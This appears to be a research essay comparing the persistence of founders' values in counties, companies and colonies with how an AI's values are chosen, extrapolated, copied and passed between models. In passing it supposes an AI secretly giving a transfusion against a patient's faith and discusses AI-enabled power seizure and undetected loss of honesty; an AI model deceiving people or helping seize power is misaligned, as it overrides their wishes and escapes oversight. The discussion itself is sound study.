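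Most of the companies were founded long before 2002, when the transcripts begin. Li and colleagues therefore measure a company's initial culture by its score when it first sold shares to the public. By then, half of the companies with known founding dates were at least nine years old. A company that scored one standard deviation higher at that point scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher in later years. When they left out years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board, the link remained but weakened somewhat over time.

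Li and colleagues also linked culture scores to the founders' backgrounds. Companies scored higher if their founders' surnames suggested ancestors from countries where people are uncomfortable with uncertainty, or if the founders came from racially diverse counties. They scored lower if there was a recession when the founders turned 24, the age at which the researchers assume people start work. Founders' growing up in a religious county made no difference to the total score, but it was associated with lower scores for innovation and, oddly, integrity.

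Li and colleagues argue that these links are probably causal, because a company doesn't choose its founders the way it chooses its executives. But founders choose what kind of company to start and where, and investors choose which founders to fund. Someone who began work in a recession might prefer a business with steady customers and little need for innovation. The founder's background would then predict the company's culture even if the type of business, rather than the founder's values, sustained it. This part of the study also used the first available score as the "initial" culture, and for an old company that score might come decades after its founding.

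Whatever the original cause, Li and colleagues found some evidence of how companies keep their cultures. Companies with high scores tended to appoint chief executives whose ancestry suggested discomfort with uncertainty. When a chief executive left because of death, illness or retirement, a successor with a very different background was more likely to leave within three years. Among 1.8 million immigrant workers, those from countries whose typical values differed from the company's also left more often. A company can therefore keep its values without changing anyone's mind if people who don't fit in stay away or leave.

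The scores measure how people talk, and managers can praise integrity for 20 years without practising it. Li and colleagues got similar results from employees' anonymous reviews, which makes it less likely that the stability only reflects how managers talk on calls with analysts. Even so, the five values are so general that two companies with the same score for "respect" might disagree about what it requires.

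### Did settler societies lose political ideas?

Haddad and Li ask whether founders' values last, while the political scientist Louis Hartz asked what happens to the values founders don't bring with them. His answer is the closest existing claim to the idea that a narrow founding group loses moral and political content. In *The Founding of New Societies*, he described the United States, Latin America, Canada, South Africa and Australia as fragments of Europe. Each kept its founders' outlook but lost the range of competing ideologies that had driven change in Europe.

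Hartz had worked out the American case in *The Liberal Tradition in America* (1955). European liberals had to fight aristocrats and established churches, and socialism later grew out of Europe's class conflicts and revolutions. Settlers in America had no feudal order to overthrow. According to Hartz, they therefore never developed real revolutionary or conservative traditions, and without these they did not develop a strong socialist movement. They agreed so completely about individual liberty and property that they came to see other views as un-American.

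This goes beyond an ordinary founder effect. Suppose a country contains landlords, merchants and labourers, and only merchants and labourers emigrate. The colony lacks the landlords' views from the start. It will also lack whatever new ideas the merchants and labourers would have developed in opposing the landlords, so it may never develop some ideas that did not exist anywhere when the founders left.

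Historians objected as soon as Hartz's book came out. *In Retrospect* (Kloppenberg, 2001) recounts that Leonard Krieger thought Hartz had made the wrong comparison, because European countries differed from one another as much as America differed from Europe. A distinctive national tradition therefore didn't need a special explanation. Adrienne Koch complained that Hartz reduced one thinker after another to whatever supported his thesis. Hartz also never defined feudalism or liberalism precisely, which makes it difficult to find evidence against his thesis.

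Kloppenberg mainly objects that Hartz ignored most of what Americans have fought about, including religion, race and the position of women. Even on economic questions, Americans did not agree as much as Hartz supposed. Before the Civil War, governments regulated business in many ways, and courts justified this by appealing to the people's welfare. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt called for a second bill of rights that would guarantee housing, medical care and work at a living wage. He won re-election on that platform.

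Hartz replied to his critics that such quarrels look small once you compare America with Europe. His reply has some merit, because Americans could disagree fiercely about slavery and still have had a narrower range of views about property than the French did. Evidence of conflict shows that Americans did not all agree, but some European positions could still have been rarer in America.

The fate of Roosevelt's programme is more damaging to Hartz's argument. Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, took up much of it, but Congress defeated it. Kloppenberg blames the Cold War, which made people suspicious of government activity, and southern Democrats who opposed equal treatment for Black Americans. If he is right, the ideas had prominent supporters in America but were defeated politically, and a historian who looks only at the laws that passed could easily conclude that nobody held them.

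Kloppenberg wants Americans to rediscover a tradition of democratic reform, which may lead him to emphasise the reformers. But his examples are enough to show that America's founders did not set permanent limits on its politics. Later Americans developed or adopted many ideas that few of the first settlers would have accepted.

### Why did two Puritan colonies turn out differently?

In 1630 English Puritans founded settlements in Massachusetts and on Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) cites the historian Karen Kupperman's work on Providence Island as an example of rapid cultural change. The colonists there abandoned their traditional values and took up large-scale slavery and privateering (attacking enemy ships for profit with official permission). Massachusetts also allowed slavery but remained mainly a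 society of family farms, towns and churches.

Neither drift nor copying error is a good explanation for what happened on Providence Island. The colony lasted only about 11 years before Spain captured it in 1641, so no new generation had time to grow up and learn the founders' values badly. The colonists changed their own conduct, or newcomers with different aims joined them.

Their circumstances are a more likely cause. Providence Island was close to Spanish shipping and had a climate suited to plantation crops, so slavery and privateering were more tempting there than in New England. The case is compatible with Zelinsky's doctrine only if the settlement doesn't count as "effective" because it didn't last. That would be a poor defence, since it could be used to dismiss any colony that changed and then failed.

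The colonists' values may also have changed less than their behaviour did. Many English Puritans in 1630 had no settled objection to slavery, and some saw attacks on Catholic Spain as a religious duty. Perhaps the founders of both colonies shared a moral outlook that barely addressed slavery, and only one group had a strong incentive to enslave people on a large scale. In that case, the omission was there from the beginning, and nobody would have noticed it if the colonists had all stayed in England.

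Two colonies are far too few to distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that similar founders don't guarantee similar societies, even for a decade.

### When do people keep their traditions?

Giuliano and Nunn try to explain why some cultures last while others change within a generation. They argue that people have more reason to follow tradition when they live in much the same conditions as their ancestors. For example, a farmer can safely plant where earlier generations planted if the local river floods every spring, but their advice may be worse than none if the river keeps changing course.

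In their model, there are two possible actions, and the right one depends on the state of the environment. Some people copy a random member of the previous generation. Others ignore tradition and work out the right action for themselves, which is costly. Let *β* be the gain from acting correctly (acting wrongly loses the same amount), *κ* the cost of working it out, and *Δ* the chance in each generation of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be right. As long as *Δ* is less than *κ*/*β*, the share of people who follow tradition settles at

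(*κ* − *Δβ*) / (*κ*(1 − *Δ*)).

Suppose *β* is 10 and *κ* is 5. If the chance of a shock is 10%, about 89% of people follow tradition. At 30% the share falls to 57%, and at 50% or more nobody follows it. Some people have to keep working things out for themselves, because copying helps only if somebody earlier in the chain of copying found the right answer.

To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence to estimate how much average temperatures changed between 20-year generations from AD 500 to 1900. They matched these changes to the places where people's ancestors had lived. Across 74 countries, people whose ancestors had less stable climates said tradition mattered less to them. An increase in instability of one standard deviation was associated with a drop in the importance of tradition of 0.2 points on a six-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation.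 The link was much weaker between ethnic groups within the same country, at about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

They also looked at behaviour. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, the estimates imply that a 10-point difference in women's labour force participation in 1970 would leave a difference of 6.6 points in 2012. In the country with the least stable climate, it would leave almost none. The daughters of immigrants to America were less likely to marry someone of the same origin if their ancestors had lived in a less stable climate. This comparison is useful because it is between people in the same American city, who face the same weather.

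The same statistical objection applies to these results as to Haddad's. Conley and Kelly appear to have retested Giuliano and Nunn's comparison of countries. With the corrections, a link that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. Most of the other studies they retested did worse.

Even if the theory is right, it can't explain why Providence Island and Massachusetts differed, because both groups of colonists came from England and had much the same ancestral climate. The model's logic applies instead to their new surroundings. Emigrants usually move somewhere unlike home, where some of their customs no longer work, so founding a colony is the kind of shock that should make people question tradition. Customs that still work should last longer. A habit of women working, for example, could be as useful in Nebraska as in Europe.

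The model assumes that actions have payoffs that people can discover. It therefore applies better to customs that help people make a living than to convictions they hold against their own interests. It does not distinguish a colonist who learns to stop planting wheat in the tropics from one who gives up an objection to slavery because slavery has become profitable, though the second change may be a loss.

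### What difference does it make who leaves?

The Puritans left England largely for religious reasons, so they were not a random sample of its people. Sending more people like them would not have made the colonies more typical of England.

The settlers Haddad studied had also chosen to move. They were mostly literate, of working age and male. She has to assume that they shared the norms of their birthplaces, although people may emigrate because they dislike those norms. As a check, she shows that immigrant women in new counties were more likely to work if they came from countries where more women worked.

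This is good evidence that immigrants brought differences between their home countries with them, but it can't show that they were typical of the people in those countries. Suppose that 40% of women work in one country and 20% in another, and that emigrants from both are unusually independent, so 50% and 30% of the emigrant women work. A study like Haddad's would detect the 20-point difference between the two groups but miss that both were ten points above their home countries.

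Later arrivals also select themselves. Haddad found that counties with a larger share of immigrants from a given country in 1850 kept attracting people from that country for decades. She suggests that people with liberal views about women may also have chosen counties already known for such views.

Later migration can therefore either erase the founders' influence or preserve it. Suppose newcomers make up 30% of a town in each generation, and everyone else takes after their parents. If the newcomers are typical of the wider country, only about 24% of the founders' original difference from the country remains after four generations. If they come because they already agree with the founders, all of it can remain. In that second case, a visitor who found the town's values unchanged after a century might credit parents and schools, when the values lasted because of who had moved in.

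### Which founding groups are missing from the record?

Researchers can survey only the places and organisations that still exist. The Shakers, a Christian sect in America, kept their rule of celibacy while their communities shrank to almost no members. A survey of towns that grew out of religious settlements would leave out the Shakers, and might also leave out groups that dropped their founders' values, quarrelled and broke up.

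This bias can make founders' values look less durable than they were, if groups that hold on to unsuitable values tend to fail, or more durable, if groups that change quickly tend to break up. Without records of the groups that failed, there is no general way to tell which effect is larger.

Li and colleagues did better than most on this point. They repeated their analysis with companies that had left the stock market for reasons other than a merger, and with companies outside the main index of large firms, and got similar results. They also found stable cultures among private companies. But all these companies had lasted long enough to hold calls with analysts or attract reviews from employees, so the study still leaves out start-ups that failed in their first year, when founders presumably matter most.

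Hartz had only a handful of settler societies to compare, and they differed in climate, in the people they conquered or enslaved, and in when Europeans arrived. Any of these could explain a political difference that he attributed to the founders. Haddad has many more cases, but her counties all belonged to one country, with the same federal laws and, later, the same newspapers and films. Their founders' norms might have lasted longer if the counties had been isolated, or disappeared faster if the counties had been poorer.

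### Persistence, drift or narrowing?

The evidence best supports the view that founders' values partly lasted. Differences between founding populations can still be visible after a century, and differences between companies often last for at least a decade, but in both cases the differences shrank. Some of what remained probably came from selective recruitment or unchanged circumstances rather than from each generation learning the founders' values.

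There is little direct evidence of drift, because none of these researchers followed the values of many similar groups over several generations. Providence Island changed quickly and in a profitable direction, so chance is not the obvious explanation. Companies with extreme culture scores tended to move back towards the average, which drift alone would not cause, though measurement error could.

It is harder to judge whether the range of views narrowed, because most of these studies measure averages. A county could keep the same average attitude to women's work for a century while its most unusual opinions disappeared. Only Hartz made a claim about the range of views, and American history is evidence against the strong version of that claim. The founders may well have left some European ideas behind, but their descendants could also draw ideas from books, immigrants, new conflicts and people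 whom the founders had excluded from power.

Companies give a clearer reason to expect the range of values to narrow, since people who don't share the prevailing ones are more likely to leave. Over time, a company could lose the people most likely to object to the founders' values, even if the founders never asked for agreement. The remaining staff wouldn't necessarily be alike in other ways. Li and colleagues found that companies with stronger early cultures later had more racially diverse workforces.

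## What does extrapolation do to the quirks of a small group?

Counties, companies and colonies keep or lose their founders' values as people arrive, leave and teach one another. An AI that extrapolates the wishes of nine programmers only predicts how those nine would change their minds, which doesn't require any new people.

The comparison with a founding population fails for extrapolation. Drift removes views that no newcomer happens to copy, but whether a programmer's view survives extrapolation depends on how that programmer would respond to new facts and arguments. Sampling affects the result only once, when somebody chooses the nine programmers. After that, reflection could bring them closer to the rest of humanity, keep them at the same distance or take them further away.

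Luck could again affect the result through the nine programmers' influence on one another, which Yudkowsky also wants the AI to predict. Over 50 imagined years, one eloquent programmer might win over the other eight. But the AI can forecast many possible histories, unlike a village, which lives through only one. Yudkowsky wants the AI to work out how widely the forecasts vary and to leave options open where they differ.

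### A toy model

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the point. Suppose people differ in how much weight they give to future generations, and σ is the standard deviation of their views today. The average of nine people chosen at random will typically be about 0.33σ from humanity's average. The AI then extrapolates everyone's views in ten steps, and each step multiplies the gap between the two averages by *m*. The final gap is

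0.33σ × *m*¹⁰.

| Starting group | *m* = 0.8 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine random people | 0.04σ | 0.33σ | 2.1σ |
| 900 random people | 0.004σ | 0.03σ | 0.2σ |
| A very large group from a circle whose average is 0.5σ from humanity's | 0.05σ | 0.5σ | 3.1σ |

If *m* is 0.8, even one random person would typically end up only about 0.11σ from humanity's average, so there would be little need to recruit more. If *m* is 1.2, it would take about 345 random people to end up as close to the average as nine random people started, and recruiting more people from an unusual circle wouldn't help.

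Drift can widen the gap only up to a limit. If nine people were followed by ten generations of successors, each copying a random member of the generation before, the typical gap would grow from 0.33σ to about 0.85σ. It could never exceed 1σ, because at worst everyone ends up with the view of one randomly chosen founder. Extrapolation has no such limit, because it can take people to views none of them held at the start.

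A large multiplier doesn't necessarily make the nine less representative, though. If each step moves everybody away from the average in the same proportion, differences among the rest of humanity also grow sixfold over ten steps, so the nine are still about a third of a standard deviation from the average. But people would disagree more, and any single compromise would suit fewer of them.

*m* depends on how human minds respond to evidence and argument, so population genetics can't supply its value. *m* could be below 1 for one question and above 1 for another.

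### Would reflection bring people together?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's wishes to become more alike. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, and these should shrink as people learn more. Two neighbours who disagree about building a dam may agree once they know whether the valley will flood. Other disagreements come from poor reasoning or from impulses that people would rather not have.

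He also argues that goodwill adds up while hatred cancels out. Some Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do some Indians and Pakistanis, so their wishes pull in opposite directions. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This argument works much better for all of humanity than for a small group. If all nine programmers come from the same side of a conflict, nobody in the value base cancels out their hostility.

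Reflection can also make a person's wishes harder to predict. Someone may be unsure what kind of person to become, and this uncertainty could affect millions of later choices. In other cases, extrapolation settles a question. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City but would move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", because he thinks reflection will mostly drive people apart. He compares a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian. We can infer little from their ideologies about whether they are polite or kind in daily life, more about how they vote and give to charity, and most about how they would redesign the universe. Almost any of their ideal worlds would be hell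 for the other three people.

One reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, is that people may give up their grand ideals once they picture the results realistically. The AI would work out what a fundamentalist would want if they expected the same consequences from each action as the AI does, rather than predict their angry reaction to being told that God doesn't exist. A Marxist who could see daily life in the planned utopia might want something less extreme. This is a good answer when ideals rest on mistaken expectations, but it is less help when two people foresee the same world and only one of them wants it.

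Another reader expected people to compromise instead of trying to conquer one another, because cooperation has increased over history. Someone objected that an algorithm doesn't have to continue a historical trend.

Armstrong suggests first finding out what people agree on, then extrapolating only that. In the toy model the order makes no difference, because averaging nine numbers and then multiplying gives the same result as multiplying first. The order would matter if people could agree on a compromise today that they would reject after developing their ideals. But agreeing first means people settle their differences while they still hold their mistaken beliefs.

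### Should programmers extrapolate only themselves?

Yudkowsky argues for including everyone as a safeguard against moral error, as well as for fairness. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who can build a superintelligence, sincerely fear making a moral mistake, and ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that could correct errors he can't see. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate his own wishes instead of trusting his present ones, and to include the whole world. They should then follow the same advice, and so should he.

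A critic could reply that people are entitled to trust their own judgement more than a terrorist's. They can consistently want al-Qaeda to consult everyone while believing that they themselves know of a better group. But the terrorists would say the same, and people outside both groups would have good reason to reject both claims.

Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who controls the AI. Arbital illustrates this with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept one that weighs the evidence. Similarly, people who expect to disagree about the result might still agree to extrapolate everyone's values.

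Arbital acknowledges that some of its arguments could support a narrower base. It recommends leaving animals out of the extrapolation partly because people would protect animals anyway if that turned out to be right on reflection. By the same reasoning, the AI could extrapolate only the project's contributors, since their extrapolated wishes would favor including everyone if that were right. Arbital responds that excluded people might withdraw their support from the project or fight to stop it, whereas animals won't.

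This answer concerns politics more than moral accuracy, so it holds whatever *m* is. But it doesn't clearly favour equal votes. A comment on the entry points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who could do a lot to obstruct the project. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach might be to give each person enough influence to keep them from opposing the project.

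#### The case for a small group

Some of Yudkowsky's readers argued that a small, like-minded group would be a better starting point than all of humanity. If the AI acts only where people agree, humanity might agree on too little for it to do anything useful. If it accepts weaker agreement, 99% of people might agree to harm the other 1%. A small group would agree on more, and if its members are decent and care what happens to humanity, their extrapolated wishes should include respect for everyone else.

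Other readers argued that extrapolating the small group is no safer if its wishes would turn out much like humanity's. People who think it is safer must then expect humanity to want something they would find repugnant, so the "respect" they offer everyone else is weaker than an equal say.

Agreement within a small group is also poor evidence of wider agreement. If a tenth of humanity would still object to something after reflection, there is a 39% chance that nine randomly chosen people would include no objector. The AI would then act where it would have held back if it had consulted everyone.

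A related proposal is to start with distinguished people, such as Nobel prize winners other than the peace laureates. Its supporters thought that scanning billions of brains might be impractical, and that such a group would have more refined values. But scientists win the prize for their discoveries, not their moral character. Extrapolation already asks what people would want if they were cleverer, so choosing clever people adds little. Laureates also come mostly from Western universities, so they are far from a random sample. Choosing people by lottery would also reduce the number of brains to scan, without that bias.

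Yudkowsky makes a similar point about choosing the wisest people. Somebody has to decide what counts as wisdom, and programmers who make that decision take over the world "by proxy". And if even the best people aren't good enough as they are, the AI has to extrapolate them anyway, so he asks why it shouldn't extrapolate everyone.

#### The risks of including everyone

A broad value base also has dangers. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after reflection, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. It suggests extrapolating everyone's wishes, then using the contributors' extrapolated wishes to give a yes or no to the result. If the answer is no, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the answer is no again, the AI shuts down.

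Under this procedure, the contributors' quirks could still make them reject a good outcome, but they couldn't impose an unusual ideal on everyone else, because the vote only lets them block outcomes.

Thomas Cederborg found a different problem, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose representatives of everybody's views bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, the AI picks one person at random as dictator. If 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, then the expected value of failing to agree is

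0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than getting nothing, so the other 99% would give up the entire future to reach a deal. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to use random dictatorship as the fallback. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discusses AI systems that take their goals from the whole global population, and argues that studying such proposals is urgent even if the first powerful AIs just follow instructions.

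In this case, a small group's lack of rare views could be an advantage. Nine random people would probably include nobody from the malicious 1%. But if they included one, that person would make up a ninth of the group, and the same bargaining rule would be even more dangerous.

### Could small differences matter greatly?

Even if the gap between two sets of values stays the same, its consequences can be larger when a more powerful AI acts on those values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024).

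Yudkowsky warned that an AI pursuing almost the right values could create a worthless future. For example, an AI whose values left out boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith asks why this warning wouldn't apply to other humans. Some of his friends think that endless repetition of a wonderful experience would be fine, or that people could live well inside a machine that simulates a happy life. If these friends still thought so after reflection, an AI that served them might produce a future that Yudkowsky would consider nearly worthless.

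Carlsmith compares moral views to train lines, an image borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several lines in the San Francisco area share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take on that stretch, but they later split and end up far apart. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, would both help a person in pain. With unlimited power, though, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it.

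A slight difference in values isn't enough for the argument to work. Suppose two groups' scores for every possible future are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. If an AI picks the future that the first group rates highest, the second group can expect 90% of the score it would have got from its own favourite, however many futures the AI can choose from. For a small difference to be disastrous, the correlation has to break down among the extreme futures, as it does when the train lines split. Carlsmith accepts that the argument's proponents need to say much more about when and why that happens.

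He presents the idea that only his own values can be trusted as where the reasoning leads if nothing stops it, not as his own conclusion. He notes that the same reasoning would rule out trusting his future self, because reading a book might change his values. He thinks many people would make a far better future than an AI that only wanted paperclips, but he calls the claim that humans would converge on reflection a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also suspects that the real problem is giving anyone so much power. People with different values live together today partly because none of them can impose their ideal on everybody.

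Readers disagreed about how far his argument goes. One imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether others starve, yet everyone would still support an AI that feeds them all. This is a good reply when people mainly want things for themselves and there is enough for everyone. It doesn't help with wishes about the whole universe, because the two utilitarians can't both get all of it used the way they want.

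Another reader suggested that people's moral theories are often just rationalisations of shared instincts. People may disagree in a survey about sacrificing one life to save ten, but they might act more alike if they were leaders who regularly had to make such choices. If so, reflection might change the theories to fit the instincts, and *m* would be below 1. A third reader doubted that anyone can reflect well alone. He thought moral progress comes from discussion among many people of roughly equal power, and a small group that controlled an AI would no longer have that kind of discussion.

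A reader who reviewed the essay two years later still found it useful to have the argument stated so plainly. One response was that Yudkowsky is probably wrong to think humans are similar enough to converge. Another was to question whether he ever claimed this, since his 2004 proposal would shut down if people's wishes didn't cohere.

#### Recent arguments about convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that if there are no independent moral truths, people with diverse starting points are unlikely to converge on the very specific values that a near-perfect future would need. They think it is more likely that only some people would converge or care about doing what is best overall, and that these people would trade with everyone else, though they warn that threats could ruin these trades.

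Trade also requires someone to trade with. If only nine people have any power and none of them holds a particular minority view, nobody is there to bargain for it. A narrow value base can therefore rule out compromise even if it would not have hindered convergence.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is more hopeful about reflection. It proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. This would be better than locking in current values, especially if those came from a few people with a shared blind spot. But it depends on good arguments moving the AI toward better values. If reflection enlarges its designers' quirks, an AI that reflects more will end up further from good values.

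Other recent work is about which small group would be in charge. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, worries that one person or a few people could use AI to seize power. He thinks future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. A commenter on the article suggested that human values may not vary very much, but that people who take over are probably much worse than average. Such founders would be selected for ruthlessness, which would be a bigger problem than sampling error.

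In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argues for having several countries write an AI's constitution together, because the AI would then be less likely to serve a single leader. Any one democracy might become authoritarian, but they are unlikely to all do so. If three countries each had an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all three would is one in 1,000. The real chance would be higher, since the same crisis could affect them all.

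### What if the designers care about everyone?

Designers can care about everyone in two different ways, and the difference decides whether a narrow group stays narrow.

Suppose nine designers all believe that a long, healthy life matters more than religious observance. Their AI has to decide how to treat a woman who refuses blood transfusions because of her faith. If the designers' values include giving weight to what other people want, the AI has to take account of her refusal, even though none of the nine shares her religion. It might predict that she would change her mind if she knew more, but it would start from her beliefs rather than the designers'.

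Suppose the designers tell the AI to do what is good for people, and it uses only the designers' idea of what is good. It might be gentle and generous towards her, but it would still give her the transfusion. It could know everything about her religion and still treat it only as an obstacle, perhaps by keeping the transfusion secret to avoid upsetting her. However much the designers care about her, her values haven't influenced what the AI is trying to achieve.

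An AI that consults other people's values brings in outside variation, as migrants do when they reach an island. In the toy model with *m* at 1.2, the values of nine random people end up 2.1σ from humanity's average. If the AI consults everyone else once at the start, and this moves the nine a fifth of the way towards humanity's average, they still end up about 1.65σ away. If it does this at every step, each step multiplies the gap by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and they end up about 0.22σ away. If the AI uses only the designers' idea of what is good for other people, the gap remains 2.1σ.

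One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought the best reason for optimism about small differences between people was that your values and mine don't have to match if part of what I want is for you to get what you want. Even a very powerful AI that served me would then have to keep checking what you want. The reader added that this concern for others might not survive reflection, and that it would depend on picking the right person.

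Other people's values reach the AI only because the designers want them to, whereas a migrant can land on an island without anyone's permission. If ten steps of reflection convinced the designers that they understood the woman's interests better than she did, the AI would stop asking her. Many people also care much more about their family and community than about strangers, as Carlsmith notes, so designers may consult some people and overlook others. Even if the designers wanted to respect everyone's wishes, those wishes would sometimes conflict, and the designers' values would still decide whether 400 million people who object strongly to killing insects outweigh billions who hardly care.

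## Do AI systems pass on values as populations do?

However designers choose a system's values, those values have to reach its later copies and successors. A model's behaviour depends largely on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a company can copy these exactly, like any other computer file. A million copies would all start out the same, as would a copy loaded in 50 years.

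So there is no drift between copies. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes *α* and *β* zero, so skill never declines. It also never improves, because nobody makes a lucky mistake for others to learn from.

Perfect copying also means that a view missing from the original is missing from every copy. If 5% of people hold a view, there is a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen founders holds it. If a hundred such groups start separate colonies, at least one colony will almost certainly have the view, and the others could learn it from there. But if a company bases one system on one such group and makes a hundred copies, there is still a 60% chance that every copy lacks the view.

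Identical copies of a model can give different answers because each also responds to the text it receives while running. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) surveyed eight models about human nature, morality and the purpose of life. Telling the models that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes changed more answers than telling them that they were philosophers, which changed few. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for others shifted more than half of the positions in the survey. But these prompts don't change the weights, so a new copy without the prompt starts from the original answers.

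Developers can also retrain a model, so exact copying doesn't fix its values permanently. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that as models become more capable, their preferences will become harder to change. It proposes tests that could refute this prediction, which for now is a conjecture.

### Can an AI lock in its users' views?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" for a state in which some ideas or values become and stay dominant while the alternatives fade. They worry about a loop in which a company trains a model on what its users say, and the model repeats their views back to them. Users who take this as independent confirmation become more confident, and the next model is trained on what they say with that added confidence.

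In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own measurements, tells the AI what they believe, and hears the AI's combined estimate. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if

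(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1.

This happens because people treat the AI's estimate as new information when it already includes what they told it, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. When Qiu and colleagues set the left-hand side to 1.1, the group converged on a false answer in all 15 simulations, and when they set it to 0.9, it converged on the truth.

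The formula seems to imply that lock-in is almost certain with millions of users, but people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows. Users can also check facts elsewhere, which the model leaves out.

Qiu and colleagues also had a small language model play 100 people who consulted an apparent expert on four controversial topics. The expert was really summarising the group's own opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions on every topic gathered near one end of the scale. But the simulated people never received new evidence, so they had little reason to move back.

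Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 real users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. People may also have started using the models for different tasks, and the researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

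If AI systems shape the views of people who later help shape the systems' values, consulting outsiders is a weaker remedy for a narrow value base. Migrants bring an island views they formed elsewhere, but outsiders who have used an AI system for years may give its designers some of the system's own views.

### What is lost when models learn from other models?

Developers sometimes train new models on text that older models wrote. This resembles cultural transmission more closely than copying weights does, because the new model learns from a sample of what the old one could have written.

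In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied chains of models in which each model learned from the output of the one before. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that in this and related work, such chains sometimes collapse towards the most likely outputs and lose the rare ones. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

Chance alone can remove rare content. Suppose one document in 10,000 expresses some moral view, and each model writes 20,000 documents to train its successor. Even if every model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the first batch has a 14% chance of containing no document with the view. After ten generations, the chance that the view has disappeared is about 71%. Models that favour likely outputs would lose it sooner, much as conformity removes minority views from a population.

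Keeping the original human text greatly reduces the random error that builds up over generations of models. Suppose a model estimates people's average answer to a moral question from a batch of human answers, then writes an equally large batch scattered around its estimate for a new model to learn from. If developers throw away the old data each time, every generation adds as much random error as the first. If they keep all of it, the new batch is half of the data in the second generation and a tenth in the tenth, so each new batch moves the estimate less than the last.

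| Generation | Expected squared error if developers replace the data | Expected squared error if they keep all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

In the right-hand column, the error is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that accumulating data prevents collapse instead of just delaying it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the error stays limited even though human text's share of the total falls towards zero as synthetic text accumulates.

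*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of human and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. An error that levels off at 1.64 times its original size is lasting damage, but not a runaway decline. The setups also differ, because *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so synthetic examples replace human ones, and allows synthetic data to differ systematically from human data. More data reduces random error but not bias, just as recruiting more founders from an unusual group doesn't make them typical.

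More recent work still treats the source of the data as crucial. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, and lists accumulating human data as one remedy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% of human data changes the outcome qualitatively.

The original text works like a written record of values, so a rare moral view can't disappear from the training data if developers keep the documents that express it. Developers also need new human writing, or their models won't learn how people's values have changed.

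Chance can also affect which version of a model developers keep. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves, test them and keep the best. Suppose every proposed change makes a model 0.2 points worse, but in half of the rounds a lucky test result makes one look like an improvement, so it is kept. The model then gets worse by an average of 0.1 points per round, while its developers record only gains. Such lucky results are more likely when more candidates are tested and less likely when the tests are larger. The paper compares the process to slightly harmful gene variants that spread by luck. A model could become less honest in the same way if the differences between versions were too small for an honesty test to measure.

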